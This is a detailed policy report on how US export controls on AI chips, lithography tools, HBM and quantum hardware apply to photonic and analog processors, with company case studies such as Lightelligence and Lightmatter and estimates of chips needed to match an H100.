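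Superconducting and spin qubits need **control electronics** that send precisely timed pulses and read the faint signals that come back. Zurich Instruments (Switzerland), Quantum Machines (Israel), Qblox (Netherlands) and Keysight (United States) sell these electronics. Many laboratories use AMD's RFSoC, the same 16 nm chip family that runs the Heidelberg photonic processor.

Larger machines may need control chips inside the refrigerator, because thousands of cables from outside would carry in too much heat. The chips then have to use very little power. Croot and colleagues estimate that control chips for 1,000 qubits would need 30 to 40 W of cooling, while pulse tubes in a large refrigerator today remove only 2 to 3 W at around 4 K. (Their stated assumptions, 1 milliwatt per channel and three or four channels per qubit, multiply to only 3 to 4 W, so the larger figure may be too high.)

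Quantum companies have a reason to want newer transistors because they use less energy. But the best-known research control chips don't need EUV, since Intel made its Horse Ridge controllers at 22 nm and IBM has built a controller at 14 nm.

A quantum computer is more likely to need leading-edge logic in the classical computer that works alongside it than in the quantum processor itself. Error correction encodes one reliable qubit in many unreliable ones, and a classical processor has to work out from constant measurements which of them have gone wrong. In a superconducting machine, it has about a microsecond to do so. IBM uses reconfigurable AMD chips for this, while Nvidia offers NVQLink, which connects quantum processors to its GPUs. A large quantum computer could therefore use the same accelerators, with the same HBM, that alternative hardware is supposed to avoid.

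### Where companies make qubits

The key part of a superconducting qubit is the Josephson junction, two pieces of superconducting metal with an insulator about a nanometre thick between them. The junction is typically more than 100 nm wide, so DUV machines can print it. The insulator's thickness matters far more than the junction's width, and the factory controls it by exposing the metal to oxygen, not by lithography.

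| Factory | Qubits | Wafer | Process | Does it need EUV? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, at Albany, New York | Superconducting | 300 mm | Research line | No |
| imec, Belgium | Superconducting | 300 mm | DUV research line | No |
| SkyWater, Minnesota | Superconducting, for D-Wave | 200 mm | 90 nm and older tools | No |
| GlobalFoundries, New York | Photonic, for PsiQuantum | 300 mm | Silicon photonics | No |
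| GlobalFoundries 22FDX | Silicon spin | 300 mm | 22 nm | No |
| Intel, Oregon | Silicon spin | 300 mm | Research line with EUV | Intel uses it |

The EUV machines at the Albany site are for research on ordinary chips, so IBM's quantum work there depends on them less than it may appear to. IBM moved the work there mainly for the larger wafers and better tools, which let it test new designs faster. PsiQuantum's chips come from the same kind of photonic production line that can make AI processors, but they also include superconducting photon detectors.

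Intel is the exception because it used EUV to pattern Tunnel Falls, a chip with 12 spin qubits released in 2023. Each electron sits under a metal gate, and the gates on Intel's research devices repeat every 50 to 100 nm. The tightest gates are too close together for a single DUV exposure. EUV is convenient for these but not necessary, because a second exposure also works. Converge Digest reports that GlobalFoundries has shown evidence of single-electron spin qubits, together with the circuits that read them, in its 22 nm process.

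Ownership may be a bigger constraint than lithography. In July 2026 IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, completed its $1.8 billion purchase of SkyWater, a chip foundry that has contracts with some of IonQ's rivals. *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission wanted to make IonQ guarantee those rivals fair access to the foundry. The other commissioner saw no threat to competition, so the agency cleared the deal without conditions. *IonQ Acquires SkyWater Technology* (Petersen, 2026) reports that SkyWater now operates as an IonQ subsidiary under its existing chief executive.

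A rival that lost access to its current factory could find many others with 90 nm tools, but it would have to redevelop its superconducting process there, which could take years.

### What the quantum controls cover

In September 2024 the United States began requiring export licences for quantum computers and many of their parts. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and other allies have adopted similar controls, and the European Union added these items to its common export control list in November 2025.

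| Item | What the US rule covers |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 34 or more qubits with low enough error rates, or 2,000 or more at any error rate |
| Qubit chips, control and measurement devices | Those designed for the computers above |
| Dilution refrigerators | At least 600 µW of cooling at 0.1 K for more than 48 hours |
| Pulse tubes | At least 1.5 W of cooling at 4.2 K |
| Cryogenic control chips | Those designed to work at 4.5 K or below |
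| Purified silicon and germanium | Material above a set isotopic purity |

The cooling formula converts 600 µW at 0.1 K to 24 µW at 0.02 K. The rule therefore covers most of the large refrigerators that Croot and colleagues describe, but leaves out many smaller laboratory models. It didn't add controls on narrow-linewidth lasers, although older rules cover some of them. Nuclear non-proliferation controls already covered helium-3.

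None of these limits depends on the process node or the lithography machine, so a quantum computer made without EUV, using only 1990s tools, can still need a licence.

The controls have also encouraged China to make its own equipment, as RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* argues. It isn't clear how many Chinese refrigerators can match a large Bluefors machine, or how reliably they run. The refrigerators also need helium-3. China's nuclear programme presumably produces some, but its output isn't public.

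## What the text of export controls covers

Export controls apply to sales across borders. If a Chinese company designs a photonic chip, makes it in China and installs it in a Chinese data centre, no foreign rule on finished chips applies. The US government can affect that chip only through what its maker has to import, such as lithography machines or memory. A rule's effect therefore depends on whether it targets the finished chip, the equipment and the fab, or the memory.

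The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the US rules. They also apply to many foreign goods made with American technology, so a TSMC chip can need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States.

### The analog paragraph of 2022

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, explicitly covered photonic and analog chips. AI chips are in entry 3A090 of the US control list. Paragraph a.3 of the original entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units, and a technical note gave examples, including units that use photonics, memristors, analog non-volatile weights or spikes. Exporters had to multiply the TOPS of all such units on a chip by 8, and a result of 4,800 or more could trigger a licence requirement for China.

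Exporters used the real bit length for digital units, but multiplying by 8 treated every analog operation as an 8-bit one. This was fairly strict on analog chips, since the weights on IBM's HERMES, for example, are accurate to only 3 or 4 bits.

A second condition made the rule much weaker by limiting it to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with chips other than volatile memory, such as DRAM. The rule did not limit the computing speed of chips with slower links. Nvidia used this gap to sell China the A800, an A100 with slower links.

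Lightmatter's Envise, the fastest of the photonic processors built so far, runs at 65.5 TOPS and would have scored 65.5 × 8 = 524, about a ninth of the limit. (One note counted each adjustable weight as an extra input, which could roughly double the score. Another told exporters to use the highest speed in the manufacturer's brochure, which gives 524.)

### Total processing performance

The analog paragraph lasted just over a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced all of 3A090.a with a shorter text, after exporters complained that the old calculation was unclear. The new text covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and measures them by total processing performance:

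TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the TOPS figure on the datasheet times the bit length of the larger input. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers some less dense chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

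The table uses published speeds. The figures for the EN100 and the Neurophos module are design targets. The EN100 figure is for 8-bit numbers, and Lightmatter rates Envise's speed in a 16-bit format.

| Chip | TOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1, analog | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Lightelligence PACE 2, photonic and digital | 64 | At most 8 | At most 512 |
| Lightmatter Envise, photonic | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
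| EnCharge EN100, smaller card, analog | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| Neurophos module, photonic | 250,000 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Envise is below every limit, even if all its optical operations count. The EN100 is right at the lower limit, but EnCharge is aiming it at laptops and workstations, and chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt up to a TPP of 4,800.

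The density test can make a photonic package look much denser than it is. The optical dies come from old production lines, so their area is excluded. In a package with large optical dies and a small 12 nm control die, only the control die's area would count. If every die has planar transistors, as at 28 nm, there is no area to divide by, and presumably only the 4,800 limit applies.

A chip above the limits may still reach China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications case by case for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 meets both conditions and has 15 times the TPP of Envise. A photonic substitute is therefore less valuable for as long as that policy lasts.

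### Whether "digital" leaves out analog and optical cores

The current text appears not to cover a chip with only analog or optical processing units, because the bureau removed the paragraph that named such units and put the word "digital" in the new one.

Few real chips are that simple, and the text can be read two ways for chips that combine digital and non-digital units. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry, defines TPP as a sum over "all processing units", not just the digital ones. It also still lists "in-memory processors" and "neural processors" among the chips that 3A090 covers. These passages support a broad reading, in which one digital unit brings a chip into the entry and its optical operations then count as well. On the narrower reading, only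 the digital units count, so PACE 2 would score 256 for its digital accelerator and nothing for its optics.

The wider reading fits the definition of TPP better, while the narrower one fits the history of the text. The entry doesn't define "digital processing unit", so an exporter with a borderline product would be wise to ask BIS for a ruling. The photonic processors built so far score below 1,600 under either reading, so the choice doesn't matter yet. If Neurophos met its targets, its chip would score more than 200 times the limit, and whether the entry covered it could depend on which reading applied.

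Two neighbouring entries are less ambiguous. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain a chip above the 3A090.a limits. Under a note to the entry, this includes analog and hybrid computers, but only if they contain such a chip. Entry 3A991.p covers any chip that reaches 8 TOPS, with no mention of "digital", so it includes Envise and Mythic's M1. These chips need a licence only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, unless the buyer or intended use triggers another rule.

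### Neural and optical computers

An older entry, 4A004, covers "neural computers" and "optical computers", but its definitions are narrow. It has no minimum speed and requires a licence for export to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls, has the same entry on its list, so the Netherlands and Japan have it too.

An optical computer must use light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements" must be "based on directly coupled optical devices". This means light from one device has to drive the next without electronics in between. Envise probably doesn't qualify, because it applies its weights electronically. A mesh of interferometers comes closer, because light passes straight from one to the next, but it only multiplies and adds, and a lawyer could argue that this isn't logic.

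The controls define a neural computer as one that imitates neurons and can change, in hardware, the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data", so it must be able to learn. Intel's Loihi and Heidelberg's BrainScaleS-2 come closest because they can learn on the chip. Mythic's M1 runs networks trained elsewhere, and an Nvidia GPU changes weights only under software control. The definition therefore excludes nearly all the hardware that runs neural networks today.

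Some components also have their own entries, such as 3A001.i, which covers fast electro-optic modulators for analog signals. At 20 GHz and above, a modulator is covered if it loses no more than 3 decibels of light and can shift the light's phase by half a wave with less than 3.3 volts, measured at low frequency. Good thin-film lithium niobate modulators can meet those conditions, so an exporter might need a licence for the modulator but not for a slow processor built around it. The control does little to hold back China, which makes such modulators itself.

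### The foundry presumption

The rule most likely to affect a photonic processor concerns its electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) introduced it in January 2025, after concerns that Chinese firms were ordering AI chips from TSMC under false descriptions. It applies to foundries and to contract companies that package and test chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. When such a company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre.

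The 2025 text offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorized chip designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and they are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same transistor count.

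For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The company can estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the highest transistor density its process allows, or work from the chip's design file.

Envise has 12 nm control dies, so the presumption applies, and its 50 billion transistors exceed even the 2029 limit. Lightmatter should be able to use the first route because it is an American designer and Envise's TPP of 1,048 is well below 4,800 and 1,600. A Chinese company with an identical design could not use that route, so its foundry would have to treat the processor as a controlled data-centre chip, even though it is only a fifth as fast as an A100.

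Lightelligence's first PACE falls outside the presumption. Its 28 nm control die uses planar transistors and a process too old for the rule to cover, and its optical dies don't trigger the rule either. A foreign foundry could therefore make something similar for a Chinese customer, unless the customer is on a US blacklist.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the presumption in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to overcome it for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A Chinese start-up with a small 12 nm control die might once have overcome the presumption by relying on the die's low transistor count, but that may no longer work. Designers elsewhere have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status, after BIS (2026) moved the deadline from April.

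The November rule also covers remote access. Exporters now need a licence for controlled chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 11,500 Envise processors. However, the rule covers only items already in the controlled classes, so exporters would not need this licence to fill a data centre with Envise processors.

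### Equipment and the fab

The equipment rules depend on what a factory makes. Their central term is "advanced-node integrated circuit", which covers three kinds of chip:

- logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors
- NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers
- DRAM of roughly the 18 nm generation or newer, or with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die

Under section 744.23 of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item under US jurisdiction, even a pump or a filter, if it knows that the item will be used in chip production in a building in China that makes advanced-node chips. If the exporter doesn't know what the building makes, it still needs a licence for listed chipmaking tools and materials.

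| Production in China | Advanced-node? |
|---|---|
| Photonic chips at 45 to 180 nm | No |
| RRAM arrays with 130 nm or 28 nm transistors | No |
| Flash arrays at 40 nm | No, because the cells are not NAND |
| 12 nm control dies for a photonic processor | Yes |
| 14 nm logic, as in the DF1000 | Yes |
| DRAM dies for HBM | Yes |

A photonic or RRAM production line at 45 to 130 nm is generally outside section 744.23 because it makes none of the three kinds of chip the section covers. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter that it had not meant the 2022 controls to affect China's older chip production. But any plant in China that makes the DF1000's 14 nm logic die is an advanced-node factory under US law, even though the chip needs no EUV or imported HBM.

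Other rules can still affect an older production line. The Entity List names companies that can receive some or all American goods only under a licence, whatever those companies make. SMIC has been on it since 2020, so an old SMIC line faces licence requirements that an identical line at an unlisted company doesn't. Section 744.23 also restricts the supply of listed parts to Chinese makers of certain chip tools, which could affect a company like Prinano if it needed American components for its nanoimprint machines.

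**Tool lists** apply to the machine itself. The US list covers 193 nm lithography machines that can print features of 45 nm or less and also align layers precisely enough. Under the list's formula, the Rayleigh criterion with k1 = 0.25, an immersion machine can print features as small as 36 nm and is covered, while a dry one can only reach 52 nm and isn't. The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's immersion machines, including older models since September 2024, and Japan has had a similar list since July 2023. A Chinese company that wanted to copy the immersion lines of AIM Photonics or AIST would therefore need a licence for the lithography machine, even if it promised to make only waveguides. It would not face this obstacle with dry 193 nm or 248 nm machines.

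### High-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added HBM to the controls in December 2024. The entry, 3A090.c, covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. An HBM3E stack delivers 1.2 terabytes a second from about 110 mm², or roughly 11 GB/s per mm². A typical LPDDR package delivers about 0.4 GB/s per mm², so machines that use LPDDR fall outside this control, as do machines that use only on-chip SRAM.

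The text may leave a gap for photonic accelerators. HBM that is already in the same package as a processor doesn't count as memory if the package's main function is processing. The processor still has to pass the TPP tests, but a slow photonic processor would pass them even with HBM attached. The gap may be only theoretical, because few companies would put expensive HBM in such a slow machine. It would matter more if BIS decided that optical operations don't count toward TPP, because a fast optical processor could then pass too.

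The rule can make it harder to produce Chinese DRAM for bonding onto logic, because dies with thousands of through-silicon vias count as advanced-node chips and the factories that make them lose access to American tools. It can't stop a Chinese company from bonding that DRAM onto Chinese logic.

### Bills on older tools and servicing

Congress may soon make the equipment rules much broader. According to @lithos_graphein's *Lithography War* (2026), the MATCH Act would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China, where about 350 are in operation, and the Senate version would also ban servicing. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

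The MATCH Act is not law. Its supporters moved in July to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export control measures, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export measures for the defence bill. But Senator Ruben Gallego has said that the MATCH Act is too broad as written and may slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely unwise", People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports.

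The MATCH Act would change the bypass argument more than any earlier rule. If the imported immersion machines stopped working for lack of parts, China's production of 7 nm digital chips would be hurt far more than its production of optical chips, which dry machines can print. But the optical chips would still need control electronics, and a 28 nm process normally uses immersion for its finest layers, so photonic companies might have to use 65 nm electronics, which would take more power and space. Chinese-made immersion machines would also become much more valuable, but their production has barely begun.

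### Should the controls cover photonics?

In 2024 the leaders of the House select committee on China wrote to the Commerce Department about Chinese progress in silicon photonics and urged it to consider export controls. Their main argument is that controls work best before a rival has its own suppliers, and that China may no longer need foreign photonic processors by the time they are good enough to matter. The 2022 rule also shows that BIS can write a performance limit that covers photonic processors.

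BIS could set such a limit by deleting the word "digital" from 3A090, or by restoring the old analog paragraph without its condition on link speed. Exporters would lose no sales today, because no photonic processor built so far would reach 1,600 TPP, but a future machine as fast as the one Neurophos promises would need a licence from the start. The main difficulty is measurement, because an analog core's precision depends on noise as well as on the length of its inputs, and exporters already found the 2022 calculation confusing. BIS could count every analog operation as 8 bits, which is crude but simple.

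A performance limit would not affect chips that China makes for itself. Slowing their production would require controls on tools, wafers or lasers, and the case for those is much weaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that its controls were meant for key items that Chinese companies need and China doesn't make. Photonics has few such items, since China already has older lithography machines and its own lithium niobate wafers. The fastest American lasers come closer to fitting that description, but a photonic processor mostly needs steady light, which its modulators then encode with data, so a control on fast lasers would have little effect on it.

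Broad controls on photonic components would also disrupt the optical links in data centres and telephone networks, which use many of the same parts. China could retaliate by restricting export licences for indium phosphide wafers. Closing the gap in 3A090 therefore looks sensible, but broad controls would probably harm American companies more than they harm China.

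## What photonic computing companies now sell

Several companies that set out to compute with light now mainly sell, or plan to sell, optical links that carry data between ordinary digital chips. Their choice of products is useful evidence of how competitive optical computing is, because they have seen their own unpublished test results and heard from customers.

### From Envise to Passage

Lightmatter presented its Envise processor in 2020 and Passage, its family of optical links, in 2021. Since then it has planned to improve the connections between chips before returning to computing. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* schedules links close to the processor for 2026, links inside the processor's package for 2027, an optical interposer underneath the chips from 2028, and Envise for 2030 or later. On the same page, readers can "explore" Passage but only "receive updates" about Envise.

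Lightmatter opened even its 2025 announcement of the *Nature* paper on Envise by saying that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips", and that it was fully committed to solving that problem for its customers.

Other start-ups moved the same way:

- **Luminous Computing**, an American company founded in 2018, began with an optical processor. By the time it raised $105 million in March 2022, it had dropped optical multiplication and planned to use light only to connect digital chips.
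- **Salience Labs**, a spin-out from Oxford, raised $11.5 million in 2022 for a photonic processor. In February 2025 it raised another $30 million, this time for an optical switch for data centres.
- **Celestial AI** dropped its planned accelerator, Orion, to concentrate on links. The chipmaker Marvell agreed in December 2025 to buy the company for about $3.25 billion, plus up to $2.25 billion more if it meets revenue targets, according to Fibre Systems' *Marvell breaks AI limits with Celestial AI Photonic Fabric technology deal*. Marvell (2026) completed the purchase on February 2.

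Celestial AI is the weakest of the three examples. Its planned accelerator, Orion, would have multiplied electronically and used light only to move data, so the company gave up on making its own accelerator rather than on optical computing.

### Why links are easier

An optical link tolerates much more noise than an optical processor. In the simplest kind of link, each symbol is either dark or bright and carries one bit. If the typical noise is 7% of the difference between dark and bright, a receiver with its threshold halfway between the two would misread only about one symbol in a trillion. The same noise would leave an analog sum with about 2 bits of precision, too little for most neural networks.

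Many fast links now use four brightness levels to send two bits per symbol. This requires a cleaner signal than two levels would, but four is far fewer than the 256 values of an 8-bit number. The receiver turns each symbol back into an exact digital value, and error-correcting codes fix occasional mistakes, so errors don't build up from link to link the way they can from layer to layer in an analog network.

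The chips in optical modules are also simpler. Lightelligence's PACE 2 card has 40,000 photonic components, about 1,000 times as many as the chip in a typical optical module, according to the company's draft prospectus of April 2026. A typical module chip therefore has about 40 components to make and control.

Optical links also face weaker competition than optical processors do. Links replace copper wires, which carry signals over shorter distances as the data rate rises, while optical processors have to beat digital chips that are still improving. A company that switches from processors to links can also keep much of what it has learned. Lightelligence says that more than half of its patents apply to both businesses.

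### Lightelligence's accounts

Lightelligence provides the best financial evidence because it sells both optical computing products and optical links, and reports separate figures for each. It started with optical computing and later put more money into links to meet near-term demand. The figures below come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published under its legal name, Shanghai Xizhi Technology.

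| Business | Revenue, first half of 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links | RMB 16.2 million | RMB 60.7 million | 275% |
| Optical computing | RMB 4.6 million | RMB 19.1 million | 313% |
| Total | RMB 20.8 million | RMB 79.8 million | 284% |

Optical links bring in about three-quarters of Lightelligence's revenue, but optical computing grew slightly faster, so the company is not abandoning it. The amounts are still small. RMB 19.1 million is about $2.8 million, enough to buy fewer than a hundred H100s at $30,000 each.

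Much of the computing revenue also seems to come from customers who are trying the technology out. Lightelligence sells an evaluation kit called Gazelle, which has a 2 × 8 optical matrix, and also supplied it to a student chip-design contest. The company first used its new PACE 2 computer in the access-control system at its own offices. It presents this as proof that optical computing works outside the laboratory. The installation is evidence of reliability, but a cheap digital chip could do the same job.

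The next processor, PACE 3, is supposed to run large language models. Its 256 × 256 optical matrix would perform about 131 TOPS at PACE 2's clock rate of 1 GHz, about a fifth of the A100's rated 8-bit speed. Lightelligence is aiming it at decoding, the stage in which a model generates its answer one token at a time. This is an odd choice for an optical multiplier, because decoding speed depends mostly on how quickly the machine can read weights and caches from memory.

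Lightelligence's own market forecasts also show a much larger market for optical links than for optical computing. Frost & Sullivan estimates in AASTOCKS's *Company Info* (2026) put China's market for scale-up optical links, which join processors so tightly that they work as one machine, at RMB 5.7 billion in 2025, and the market for optical computing products at RMB 63.7 million, about a ninetieth as much. The forecasts for 2030 are RMB 180.5 billion and RMB 1.46 billion, which would widen the gap. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

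Lightelligence listed in Hong Kong on April 28, 2026, and its shares closed 384% above the offer price, valuing the company at $10.4 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut*. That was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Kenny Ng, a strategist at Everbright Securities International, told China Daily (2026) that investors were betting on profits once the sector reaches large-scale commercialization. The share price doesn't show how much of that bet is on computing rather than links.

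### How export controls reached an optical processor

Lightelligence's draft prospectus also bears on whether optical processors escape export controls. The company's lawyers advised that it designs no advanced-node chips and needs no US export licence for its current business. Their advice is consistent with the low performance scores of existing photonic processors.

Lightelligence had to change foundries. Its previous manufacturer, which it calls "Supplier F", completed its last production order for the PACE 2 design in June 2024. By March 2025, after unspecified circumstances affected shipments of PACE 2 wafers, Lightelligence had decided to move later projects to foundries in mainland China. It connects the move to changes in US export control policy.

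The timing suggests that the foundry presumption of January 2025 played a part. If so, the problem was probably the electronic die, because optical dies don't trigger that rule. PACE 3 will test the new suppliers. By the interim results, PACE 3's optical die had come back from the factory, but Lightelligence reported only that it had sent off the electronic one.

Lightelligence also depends on design software that it licenses from companies in China, Ireland and the United States. The licences expire in late 2026 or early 2027. The company planned to sign multi-year renewals in mid-2026, but warns that new US restrictions could cut off updates and support, a risk that using an older production line would not remove.

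### The companies still building optical processors

**Q.ANT**, the German maker of lithium niobate processors, has delivered its first-generation system to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, a public research facility near Munich, which installed it in July 2025. Q.ANT rated that processor at 100 million operations a second, and Envise is more than 600,000 times faster, so the centre bought it to explore the technology and not for its computing power. In November 2025 Q.ANT announced a second generation, with deliveries due in the first half of 2026.

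Investors are still funding this work. Lumai, an Oxford spin-out that computes with light in open space, raised more than $10 million in April 2025. In July 2025, Q.ANT raised €62 million and the French start-up Arago raised $26 million. Neurophos, whose tiny modulators are still unproven at full scale, raised $110 million in January 2026.

These four rounds total roughly $220 million, about a fifteenth of what Marvell paid upfront for Celestial AI. The rounds show that some well-informed investors think optical computing has a chance. But a venture investor can back a company that will probably fail if the possible return is large enough, so the funding is much weaker evidence than repeat orders would be.

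### Links strengthen the existing supply chain

A factory can make the optical part of a link on old tools, but the link is only useful with a processor at each end. In January 2026 Lightmatter began working with Global Unichip (GUC), a chip design company whose largest shareholder is TSMC, to build Passage into custom AI processors for large cloud companies. Such processors normally use TSMC's newest nodes and HBM. Marvell's *Photonic Fabric™ Technology* describes optical chiplets that also sit inside the AI processor's package and says they cut the power used by the network between processors by about 75%.

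The photonics companies' main customers also buy leading-edge logic, HBM and advanced packaging. Better optical links make large clusters of those chips more useful, which should increase demand for all three. These links also use the same scarce indium phosphide lasers as photonic processors.

### Joining many weaker chips

Optical links might help a country with older chips even more, because it needs to connect more chips to get the same computing power. Shanghai Xizhi Technology argues that China's difficulties with advanced nodes will force it to move from copper to optical links faster than other countries.

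Lightelligence sells LightSphere X, a system that uses optical switches to connect Chinese GPUs. The company says the core optical parts can come from mature production lines. In July 2026 it announced a working cluster of several thousand GPUs. It also says the system raises utilization, the share of the chips' rated speed that a model uses, by more than 50%. If utilization rose from 30% to 45%, for example, 1,000 chips would do as much work as 1,500 did before. That would be a large gain, but a country can't repeat it indefinitely, because utilization can't exceed 100%.

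Huawei is the main test case. DIGITIMES reported in September 2025 that Huawei and Baidu were promoting tightly linked clusters, called supernodes, to sidestep limits on chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C processors with 6,912 optical modules, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 much faster processors, mostly with copper. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025.

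| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 300,000 TFLOPS | 180,000 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

Huawei's system is theoretically about 1.7 times as fast, although its processors use 7 nm dies made without EUV. It uses 2.3 times as much power per operation, which matters less in a country with plenty of electricity. The comparison is good evidence that optical links can make up for slower chips within a single machine.

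But optical links don't remove the need for HBM. Each Ascend 910C has eight stacks, so Huawei's system has 3,072, compared with 576 newer stacks in Nvidia's. Huawei avoids depending on EUV by using more processors, which makes it more dependent on HBM. Links also can't increase the number of processors that Chinese factories produce.

Huawei's lead in this business appears to be large. Lightelligence had 1.4% of China's scale-up market in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* puts its share among independent suppliers at 88.3%. If both figures use the same market definition, independent suppliers together had only about 1.6% of the market. Companies that put links into their own AI systems must have accounted for nearly all the rest, and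 Huawei is presumably the largest of them.

### What a state might pay for

A company's choice of products shows what it expects to be profitable, not what is possible. According to its roadmap, Lightmatter is selling links first but expects optical computing to work eventually. Its American customers can also buy the best GPUs, while a government that couldn't buy them might accept an optical processor that was slower, more expensive and harder to program.

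Lightelligence gives a rough idea of what happens when a government helps. It received RMB 191.7 million in government grants in 2025, nearly twice its revenue of RMB 106.4 million. It still earns most of its revenue from optical links, even though US controls restrict China's access to the best GPUs. But the grants came to only about $28 million, far less than a government would spend on a serious national programme, so they are weak evidence of what billions of dollars could achieve.

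A much larger budget could buy more optical chips, better converters and more electricity, but it would also have to fund research on precision and memory that might not succeed. China could instead spend the money on 7 nm digital chips and optical links between them, an approach Huawei has already shown to work.

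## Estimates of the AI computing power mature fabs could supply

Nobody has yet built photonic or analog processors in the numbers that a large AI data centre would need. A simple way to estimate the power and chip area needed to match an ordinary accelerator is to divide the accelerator's speed by that of one alternative chip, then multiply the result by the alternative chip's power and area. This method favours the alternatives because it leaves out their memory, links and defective chips.

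### Matching an H100

Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 W, including its HBM. Lightmatter's Envise performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 79.6 W of electrical and optical power. Matching one H100's throughput therefore takes about 15 Envise processors (989 / 65.5), which together draw about 1.2 kW.

The optical cores of those 15 processors cover about 21,100 mm², or 30% of a 300 mm wafer. The processors also need control dies, which would take up about as much area as the optical cores if they hold nearly all of Envise's 50 billion transistors at the density of Intel's 14 nm Loihi.

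The table repeats the calculation for Mythic's M1, for IBM's HERMES in its more accurate mode, and for two digital chips, Nvidia's A100 and Google's first TPU, a 2015 AI chip that performs 92 trillion operations a second on 75 W. The M1, HERMES and the TPU use 8-bit numbers, so they have to match the H100's 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second.

| Chip | Process | Chips per H100 | Power per H100 | Power for 100,000 H100s | Wafers for 100,000 H100s |
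|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envise, photonic | 12 nm control dies | 15 | 1.2 kW | 120 MW | 30,000 optical, about 30,000 at 12 nm |
| Mythic M1, analog | 40 nm | 79 | 0.2–0.3 kW | 24–32 MW | Up to 33,000 |
| HERMES, analog | 14 nm | 123 | 0.8 kW | 80 MW | 25,000 |
| Google TPU, digital | 28 nm | 22 | 1.6 kW | 160 MW | Up to 10,000 |
| A100, digital | 7 nm without EUV | 3.2 | 1.3 kW | 127 MW | 3,700 |

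The optical and analog cores would take 30,000 wafers a year, or 2,500 a month. Supplying them isn't the obstacle, since China has about half of the world's capacity for mature and commodity chips, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Assembling 1.5 million Envise packages, each with its own laser light, would be much harder than supplying the wafers.

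The TPU and the photonic chip Envise both have 65,536 multipliers, but the TPU runs them at 700 MHz instead of 500 MHz and fits them into less than a quarter of the area of Envise's optical cores. Envise does use a more demanding number format. Even so, a country limited to 28 nm could build TPUs without any optics, although the TPU's slow memory often kept it well below its rated speed.

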